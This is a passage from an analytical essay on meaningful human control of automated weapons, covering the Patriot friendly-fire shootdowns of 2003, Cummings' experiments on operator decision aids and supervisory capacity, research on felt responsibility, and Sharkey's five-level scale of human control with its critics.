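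The software misclassified a descending aircraft as a missile because its criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts write that the algorithm was "trained on a data set", but the board describes criteria programmed by people, who could have narrowed them before the war.

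The identification equipment failed on both the battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft could reply to a challenge in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or Mode 1, which is not. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado passed a Mode 4 check before its engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

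The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the attack. It also thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. That is less certain, because a transponder without power presumably would not have replied in either mode.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. They were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not cover spotting false alarms. They had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would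 probably have reclassified the track as its path changed.

Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says that it was semi-autonomous and that an operator accepted the wrong identification. Hawley implies that it was automatic. The British summary fits Scharre's account better, since it describes a crew who decided to engage and then launched. If he is right, the Tornado might have survived had the crew done nothing for a little longer.

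U.S. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss on their own. That seems too strong, because a working transponder would have prevented the loss.

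### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home had named American Patriots among his main worries. Radar interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant this as an order to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

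The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and detected White's aircraft instead.

Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now meant "fire". Hawley does not say how long anyone had to react or whether White's transponder was answering, so this case is less informative about time pressure than the Tornado shootdown.

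The official inquiry found that two batteries had misidentified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain the misidentification or describe the violations. Hawley, however, maintains that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if training and command habits no longer matched the written procedure.

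### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But about 60 batteries were operating beneath coalition air traffic of 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

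With that ratio, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft, although these were only about one in 20,000 flights.

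False alarms outnumbered shootdowns. Bode and Watts quote a reporter embedded with Patriot batteries who described operators seeing missile tracks where there was nothing, and others that were American aircraft. On 25 March, an American F-16's instruments showed a radar locking on to the aircraft, and the pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

A crew that knew these odds would have treated a missile symbol as a reason to check more closely. The Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the software and that the operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. The board also noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

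### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant at the right moment, in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley then studied the question for the Army. He concluded that the Army had moved its operators from controlling the system to monitoring it and had assumed that monitoring was easier.

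He argues that it is harder, for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave in her account of control rooms. A Patriot operator may have only seconds to judge whether a complicated program has made a mistake, and needs to know how the program works and where it fails.

Patriot training relied too heavily on rote drills, and soldiers qualified for duty by completing them. Hawley calls the resulting skills "brittle", the same word he uses for the software, because both handled expected situations but failed in unusual ones. The Army also moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. According to an account that Bode and Watts cite, the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

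The organisation made this worse by teaching crews that the system was right. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. The Army required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience people thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement.

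Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned of the dangers of automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything in it. Broad warnings about over-trust would fit many accidents, but he had also argued at the time specifically against using Patriot in automatic mode, and the British board and the Defense Science Board criticised the same over-trust.

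Scharre sees the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Hawley uses the term too. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. Interference, a standby rule, an ambiguous order and a seeker combined in the F/A-18 case in a way that few people would have foreseen, but in the Tornado case the weakness of Mode 4 was already known and anyone could have checked the broad criteria.

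*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how militaries buy software. Contractors settle the design early, and operators try it only when changes are too expensive. In the paper, Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire and teaches trainees to query the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short and reported that similar incidents kept occurring in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Friendly fire also happens with air defences other than Patriot. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024.

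### What a veto is worth

A veto helps only if the operator can tell a mistaken engagement from a correct one. Suppose an operator knows that two in every eleven tracks labeled as missiles are really friendly aircraft, but sees only the same missile symbol for each. Letting every engagement proceed would destroy two friendly aircraft, while vetoing them all would let nine missiles through. Extra time wouldn't help, because the operator has no other information to examine.

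The operator needs evidence that the computer has not already used. The lack of an IFF reply was already one of the characteristics the Patriot software used to identify hostile missiles. The crew may have taken the Tornado's missing reply as confirmation, but that would have been counting the same fact twice. The battalion's air picture would have been a separate source, and with a working link, a minute might have been long enough to consult it.

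Expertise can partly make up for a missing source of information. An operator who knew how Iraqi missiles flew could have compared the track's height and speed with its label and doubted the label. That judgement would have been the operator's own, even though it relied on the same radar. The crew's training had neglected this skill.

A similar problem arose in January 2020, when an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran. According to the Iranian commander's account, as related by Bode and Watts, the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach their superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to decide. This type of system usually operates without a link to the wider radar network, so the crew had little information to check the warnings against.

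### A low standard set by practice

Bode and Watts argue that such conditions are typical of air defence. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range "close-in" systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six designed to stop ballistic missiles. They described each system's automated functions but did not score the operator's role numerically. They classed operators as in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly a system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once.

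Many of the close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts argue that at these speeds, even an operator whose approval is required has in practice only a brief chance to object.

Their larger claim is about norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate. Militaries have gradually given machines more of the work for decades. No government openly decided that a few seconds of supervision was enough, but practice made it seem normal. Diplomats now negotiating over meaningful human control may therefore start from a weak standard without noticing. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that two existing systems, Iron Dome and Phalanx, seemed to fall within the bounds of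 meaningful control.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the machines can do than of how people use them. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and the rules under which crews fire are mostly secret, as Bode and Watts acknowledge. Their detailed cases are all disasters, so they cannot show how often supervision works. The American response in 2003 counts somewhat against the idea that states simply accept weak control, because the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to decide when to fire.

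### Limits set beforehand

The effects of that decision support the usual defence of automation, that people are too slow to stop missiles. The new rule required specific authorisation from the Air Force for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can, so, in Hawley's view, the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that some situations need near-autonomous operation, because a crew that tried to check every missile in a mass attack would be overwhelmed.

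Control then has to come mostly before the engagement, through limits on what the system may attack, where and for how long. For example, a crew might switch on a ship's gun only during an alert, far from air routes, and set it to fire only at objects approaching at missile speed. Almost anything that meets those conditions is a missile. The commander has made one judgement about a whole class of targets, so the operator has little left to judge. This falls short of the control over individual attacks that Article 36 asked for, but it can still determine what the weapon is able to hit.

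The Patriot cases show how such limits fail. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have restricted the targets, but they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The Tornado kept to the published return height and speed, and the Ministry of Defence summary says it might have flown another route if planners had considered the Patriots' positions and missile range. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended safe return corridors. Standby was meant to limit when a battery could fire, but one misunderstood order removed that limit.

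Limits also depend on assumptions that can stop being true. Patriot inherited Safeguard's automatic logic largely unchanged, which made sense at the edge of space but became dangerous among friendly aircraft. Somebody has to keep checking that the system is still operating in the conditions its limits were designed for, and that person needs the information to judge this and the authority to switch off the automatic mode.

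### The moral crumple zone

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile after launch. The board held that there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

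The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such operators a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the person nearest the controls can absorb the blame for the technology and the organisation behind it, even though that person may have had very little control. A veto that nobody could realistically use makes the problem worse, because an inquiry can later point to a moment when the operator might have stopped the attack.

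Methods of investigation can encourage this. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on the Tornado, notes that investigators who trace an accident back through a chain of events usually stop when they find an operator to blame. They rarely find an earlier event that explains the operator's decision, because the explanation may lie in the system's design or the culture around it.

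The idea fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, because Central Command accepted that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules, and the British board spread responsibility widely. The idea can also excuse too much. The tactical director gave the order that led to the launch, and knowing which mode the batteries were in was arguably part of his job. A fair inquiry would ask what the Army had taught him about that order, and whether the people who devised the standby rule had considered what would happen when someone said "ready".

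## The Tomahawk experiments: approving a plan, and how many missiles one person can supervise

In an experiment, researchers can give people the kind of problem the Patriot crews faced and change what the machine shows them to see whether their decisions change. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automatic systems, did this with colleagues in the 2000s, partly with Navy funding. They tested whether a computer's recommendation helps people choose well, and estimated how many aircraft one person can supervise. Cummings also argued that a weapon's interface can weaken its operator's sense of responsibility, an idea that later experiments bear on.

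The work began with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was developing. Earlier Tomahawks could hit a target about 1,000 miles away, but nobody could redirect them after launch. The new missile could circle over a battlefield until an operator sent it to an "emergent" target, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that had just revealed its position by transmitting. The Navy thought it might launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike, far too many for an operator to compare unaided.

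### Choosing a missile with and without advice

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain divided the operator's choice into two steps. The first, finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, follows fixed rules, and they were willing to leave it to a computer. The second, picking the best of those missiles, is harder to automate because the answer may depend on something the software doesn't know, such as an intelligence report that another target will probably appear soon. They ran an experiment to test whether the computer should give advice at this second step.

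Seventy engineering students at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz took part. Each student heard a scenario, saw a map of the missiles and targets, and received a paper table with a row for each missile and a column for each target. The table gave the time left to decide wherever a missile could still switch to the new target. The student circled a missile on the table while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch.

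Every student did this once with the plain table and once with a table that included the computer's advice. The advice appeared as a small circle beside each of three candidates, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The algorithm based its ratings on the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling. For half the students, the scenario included intelligence that the algorithm left out and that made its top choice wrong.

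| Comparison | Decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against no advice | Significantly faster with advice (p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .222) |
| Wrong advice against right advice | No significant difference | Significantly lower with wrong advice (p = .024) |

The advice made the students faster but not more accurate overall. Those given wrong advice took about as long as those given right advice, which suggests that many did not stop to work through the conflict between the intelligence and the black circle.

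The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks. Students with wrong advice also had a harder problem, because they had to combine the table with a piece of intelligence. Cummings and Guerlain report no comparison with unaided students who were given the same intelligence, so the effect of the wrong advice can't be separated from the effect of the harder problem. They also used McNemar's test, which is an odd fit because it is for paired answers from the same people. Each student saw the advice only once, so those who had right advice and those who had wrong advice were different people. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect.

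The sample and the task also limit what the experiment can show about weapons. The participants were students, since no operators of the new missile existed yet, and each completed only one aided trial, so the experiment could not show how trust develops over months of use. They chose a missile for a target that someone else had already approved, so they did not have to judge whether the attack was lawful. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, uses the result to argue against software that selects a target for a person to approve, which is a considerably different task from choosing a missile.

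Still, the designers' caution was reasonable. In their next prototype, the computer listed every missile that could reach the target but did not recommend one.

### Why a single answer gets less checking

With a plain table, the operator has to compare the fuel, timing and priorities of each missile to work out which is best. With a recommendation, the operator looks for a reason to reject it, and if nothing on the screen looks wrong, can approve it without having compared anything. To check the recommendation properly, the operator would still have to work out which missile is best.

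An operator who sees only one recommendation also can't tell how close the decision was. Suppose missile A scores 81 and missile B scores 80, but B is better placed for a second target that the operator expects. The operator can easily choose B if both options are shown, but may not know B was available if the display shows only "use A". Seeing several options helps because their differences prompt the operator to ask which difference matters. A tool for comparing options helps more if it shows the facts behind each one.

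Ranking the options can undo much of this benefit, because the top one becomes the default. Cummings and Guerlain said their experiment compared the two lowest levels on a ten-level scale of automation, but shading one missile black comes close to level 4, where the computer suggests one alternative. The experiment therefore did not compare a single answer with several unranked ones, and the case for showing several rests more on reasoning and other studies.

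In one such study, Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Cummings and Guerlain report that pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the situation and not recommend actions. This seems too strict as a general rule. If the advice is nearly always right and the operator has very little time, following it may save more lives than checking it would.

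### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The Navy also needed to know how many missiles to give each operator, which Cummings and Guerlain examined in a companion study in 2007. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite it among simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 unmanned aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. They also cite it for the finding that performance drops significantly once operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that measure, the number of missiles matters mainly because of the work they create, so a few missiles that need constant replanning could overload an operator who could otherwise manage a dozen.

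Researchers working on ground robots had already proposed a formula for the maximum. It uses the time a vehicle can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable (NT, for "neglect time") and the time a person needs to put it right (IT, for "interaction time"):

capacity = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 100 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies, the operator can attend to five others, so one person can supervise 100/20 + 1 = 6 drones. This assumes perfect timing and keeps the operator busy for the whole 120-second cycle. If performance drops when the operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the same person can supervise only about four.

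Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator (WT):

capacity = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 15 seconds, the estimate becomes 100/(20 + 15) + 1, or about 3.9. A cautious planner would round down and assign three drones.

A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were active-duty officers or officer trainees, and nine had some experience as pilots. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, an easier one with 7 events that required a change of plan and a harder one with 13.

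Each participant worked with one of four kinds of support, with three people in each group. The simplest was a text table of the schedule, and the second showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. The third also marked upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to relieve them. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

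Most of the delay came from problems that nobody had noticed. Waits of this kind averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting their turn, and made up 72 per cent of all waiting in the harder session. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of support. It fell least with automatic firing, where the operator had least to do.

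The people who received recommendations had particular trouble in the harder session because they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones needing attention. The computer's suggestions sometimes made this worse, because fixing one conflict could create another. These people spent too long on the advice, whereas the danger in the Tomahawk experiment was that people would accept it too quickly. Each group had only three people, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other settings.

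### What the formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. It assumes identical vehicles that don't affect one another and uses average times, whereas in a battle several vehicles may need a decision in the same few seconds. Under the formula, a vehicle also needs no attention as long as it performs its task, even if it is a drone flying on schedule towards a bus full of civilians.

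Above all, the formula leaves out the time needed to judge whether an attack is lawful. In the simulation, an operator could fire once an armed drone was over its assigned target within the permitted period. A real operator may also have to find out who is in the building, weigh the expected civilian harm and check again shortly before impact. If this took one minute per attack, the formula would give 100/(20 + 15 + 60) + 1, or about two drones, in the example above. The minute is only an illustration, since some judgements take seconds and others require waiting hours for better information.

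Even with that time added, the formula always gives a capacity above one because of the "+ 1", so it cannot show that one vehicle is too many. If a proper judgement took ten minutes and the target would be gone in one minute, the formula would still give a capacity of about 1.2. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were dealing with a single track, but they could not find out what it was in time.

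More autonomy also raises the estimate, because the person makes fewer of the decisions. If a drone could find and attack targets for an hour without help, NT would be 3,600 seconds, and with the same 20 seconds of attention and 15 of waiting, one person could supposedly supervise more than 100 drones. The formula can help a military decide how many operators it needs to keep its vehicles working, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks those operators can control.

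### The moral buffer

An operator might have enough time to judge an attack and still not feel that the decision is theirs. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls an interface that has this effect a "moral buffer" because it lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. She relates this to the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people switch off their own moral standards to do something reprehensible. A buffer makes that easier by putting an object or a procedure between the person and the act, and the person may not notice it happening.

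Part of her argument is about distance. She cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who holds that soldiers resist killing at close range but almost never refuse to fire from far away. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an authority figure told people to give another person fake electric shocks that they believed were real. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent when the victim was out of sight. This is good evidence that distance matters, but it isn't specific to computers, since an artillery crew is also far from the people it kills.

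The other part is that the computer can seem to be the one deciding. In a study that Cummings cites, Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 computer science students and found that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Cummings suggests that a group may share responsibility with a computer as if it were another member. Her main example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but she warns that overworked staff might come to follow it routinely and feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. She gives no evidence that doctors behaved this way.

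She also objects to the cheerful cartoon dog that served as the help feature in a military planning tool, because it might make planning deadly strikes feel like a game. The dog was in poor taste, but she has no data on whether it affected anyone's decisions.

The idea therefore contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that working through a machine makes people feel less responsible, and the second is that people who feel less responsible take less care. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes, supports the second. People in a flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors than others. This suggests that accountability encourages checking, but it doesn't show that using a computer reduces accountability.

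### Felt responsibility and actual decisions

Psychologists distinguish the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something by one's own action, from the sense of responsibility for the result. They can ask people how responsible they feel, but people may give the answer they think sounds best. They can measure agency indirectly, using what is called intentional binding. The gap between an action and its effect seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily than when they are passive. A researcher can therefore play a tone after a button press, ask how long the gap was, and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of stronger agency.

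In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) used both measures with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators looking at a radar grid. In the difficult trials, five allies would die if the cadet left an enemy alone, while attacking carried a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. At the lowest level of assistance, the display outlined the danger area. The next level added a scale showing the risk, and the highest replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation.

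The cadets rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the outline, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, although the drop from 72 to 59 was not statistically significant. Their time estimates did not change with the level of assistance, so the indirect measure showed no loss of agency. In an earlier flight simulation, Berberian and colleagues had found such a loss as automation increased. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the two measures may reflect different mental processes.

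The assistance did not significantly affect how often the cadets attacked. They chose the option with the lower expected losses in 94 per cent of trials with the outline, 93 per cent with the risk scale and 96 per cent with the recommendation. So the cadets felt less responsible when they had a recommendation, but they did not choose worse. The recommendation always favoured the option with the lower expected losses (except where the two were equal), so it was sensible to follow it. It may be accurate to feel less than fully responsible for a decision made with a good adviser.

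A second experiment, in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), added risks to civilians and buildings, and a time limit. The 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI. Their average sense of responsibility, on the same scale, was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. The shorter time limit lowered it from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues cite their own *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) for the same link between AI and a weaker sense of responsibility.

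These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and the participants still rated themselves as clearly responsible. Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may lead people to over-rely on the machine, but responsibility ratings can't show that. The situation is the only factor they report as affecting how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of cases where it was clearly justified, 60 per cent of morally difficult cases and 2 per cent of cases where it was clearly wrong.

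The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* tests over-reliance more directly, because some of the AI's advice in a similar drone task was obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make the wrong and morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. Time pressure did not increase this effect, as the researchers had expected it to. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, but they seem to have adjusted their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. This complicates the moral buffer explanation, since it suggests that bad advice can influence people who have not simply handed responsibility to the machine.

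The kind of assistance probably matters too. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested software that labels objects on a screen as people, vehicles or buildings. The labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple battlefield scenarios, where participants felt confident in what they could see for themselves. The labels didn't recommend whether to shoot, and participants could check them against their own view of the scene.

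An order affects people's sense of responsibility much more than advice does. In *Only giving orders?*, an experiment with electric shocks, people rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose freely and 41 per cent when they followed orders, and the indirect measure of agency fell as well, though Salatino and colleagues used a different scale. Cummings worried most about interfaces that users see as a legitimate authority. If a commander expects operators to accept the computer's choice and to explain every refusal, the computer's advice may begin to work like an order.

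Experiments outside the military give better evidence that using a machine can change moral behaviour as well as feelings. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, who acted less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. However, cheating on a delegated task is very different from approving a strike that could kill people. To test the moral buffer in targeting, researchers would have to measure how responsible operators feel and record what they check before they approve a strike, including when the machine is wrong.

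## A five-level scale of human control, and its critics

Cummings wrote for people who design interfaces. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, took findings like hers to the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva and argued that some ways of dividing the work between a person and a program are unacceptable. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) sketched a five-level scale in *Losing control of our humanity*, and Sharkey (2016) presented such a scale in *Staying in the loop*, part of a book on the law and ethics of these weapons. In 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey chairs and which has no connection with the Red Cross, submitted a short version to the United Nations talks.

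### Where Sharkey draws the line

| Level | Division of the work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
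| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

The first three levels all keep a person in the loop, so a government that promises "a human in the loop" could mean any of them. Sharkey draws his line between levels 2 and 3, which the usual terms do not separate.

At level 1, the person knows the target area at the time of the attack, can react to changes since the attack was planned, has time to think and can quickly call the attack off. At level 2, the person chooses from a list of targets, which is acceptable only if they think as carefully about those targets as at level 1, including whether any of them is lawful. Sharkey is particularly worried about ranked lists, because people tend to take the top item unless they have time and attention to spare. Sharkey and Brehm would also require the person to choose the target where an attack would probably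 cause the least civilian harm.

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it before a deadline. The law of armed conflict presumes, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, but an operator who is in doubt and does nothing lets the attack proceed. Sharkey's example is the two Patriot shootdowns, which he misdates to 2004. Level 5 is an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, and Sharkey and Brehm argued that such weapons could not comply with international law.

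He ends with five conditions for meaningful control. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to think about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm the attack may do, including by accident;
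5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

ICRAC (2014) had already presented the same demands to diplomats as three conditions. The demands also match Sharkey's description of level 1 almost word for word. Level 1 by definition includes good information, ample time and an attentive operator, while the definitions of levels 2 and 3 cover only who proposes and who decides. The scale therefore compares level 1 at its best with level 3 at its worst. The captain of USS Vincennes met few of the five conditions, even though no program proposed a target to him.

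### Four properties of automatic reasoning

The scale is based on the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Sharkey takes four properties of automatic thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). To see how each might mislead an operator, suppose a drone's camera shows three men at dusk lifting long, thin objects into a pickup truck beside a farm wall. Software has drawn a red box around the truck and labelled it "weapons transfer". The operator has 20 seconds to approve an attack.

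Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt. For example, when a picture is too coarse to show whether objects are rifles, rakes or lengths of pipe, the operator may see rifles without being aware of choosing between three possibilities.

It also invents causes and intentions. One of the men glances at the sky and walks quickly to the cab. An operator who already believes the men have rifles will assume this man is checking for drones and getting ready to flee, though he may just have felt rain. Sharkey gives a similar example, in which muck rakes being loaded on to a truck are mistaken for rifles.

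Automatic reasoning is also biased towards believing and confirming. The operator reads the label before forming a view of the scene, and accepting the label takes no effort. The operator then looks for a barrel or a stock and finds a shape that could be one, but doesn't check for the teeth of a rake.

Finally, automatic reasoning ignores absent evidence. The camera doesn't show the field behind the wall, where other people may be raking hay, or what the men were doing ten minutes earlier. The operator notices only that the visible evidence fits together. Kahneman calls this "what you see is all there is". Sharkey imagines a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until a wider view shows a wolf hunting his goats.

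These mistakes need different remedies. With more time, the operator could list what else the objects might be. But an hour with the same short clip would reveal nothing about the field, so the operator would also need another camera angle or someone on the ground to ask. Removing the software would leave much of the danger in place, because a soldier with only binoculars could make all of these mistakes too, although the label makes confirmation bias worse.

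### Does the evidence rule out every approve button?

Sharkey cites one weapons experiment, the Tomahawk study, to support his verdict on level 3. Apart from its other weaknesses, the study doesn't match level 3 well, because its three shaded candidates were closer to level 2's ranked list than to level 3's single proposal. It also didn't compare hurried students with unhurried ones, so it can't show whether people with plenty of time would still accept a bad proposal.

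A 1979 experiment he cites for confirmation bias casts some doubt on deliberation as a remedy. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked, and both reported ending up more convinced of their own view. Reading and criticising research is surely slow, deliberate thinking, so time to think may not help an operator much unless something also prompts them to look for contrary evidence.

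The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also unclear in some cases. Suppose a program lists ten targets and the unit has enough drones to strike them all. An operator who "chooses which to attack" will go down the list accepting or rejecting each one, just as at level 3. Because the operator doesn't have to choose between the targets, most of the benefit of comparing them is lost.

The evidence supports a narrower rule, that approval is worth little when the operator has only seconds or can consult only the program's own display. Analysts who spend an hour on each proposal and check it against sources the program hasn't used may have better control than someone choosing hurriedly from a list. Sharkey could reply that militaries buy such software to work faster, so analysts will get less time, and that it is easier to check whether a system has an approve button than whether its operators are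 thinking. These are good practical reasons for a firm line at level 3, but they concern how institutions behave, and the psychology he cites doesn't establish them.

### How the two-systems picture has held up

Sharkey writes that over 100 years of research support dividing reasoning into two types. Psychologists broadly agree that people think in both ways but dispute whether these are two distinct kinds of process. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh object that the features supposed to occur together, such as being fast, unconscious and unintended, often don't. An experienced driver's braking, for example, is fast and nearly effortless but also intentional.

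Defenders of the distinction had already narrowed it somewhat. Evans and Stanovich argued in 2013 that most of the listed features are only typical, and that the slow type's defining feature is its need for working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. This narrower version still supports Sharkey's claim that stress and distraction disrupt deliberation.

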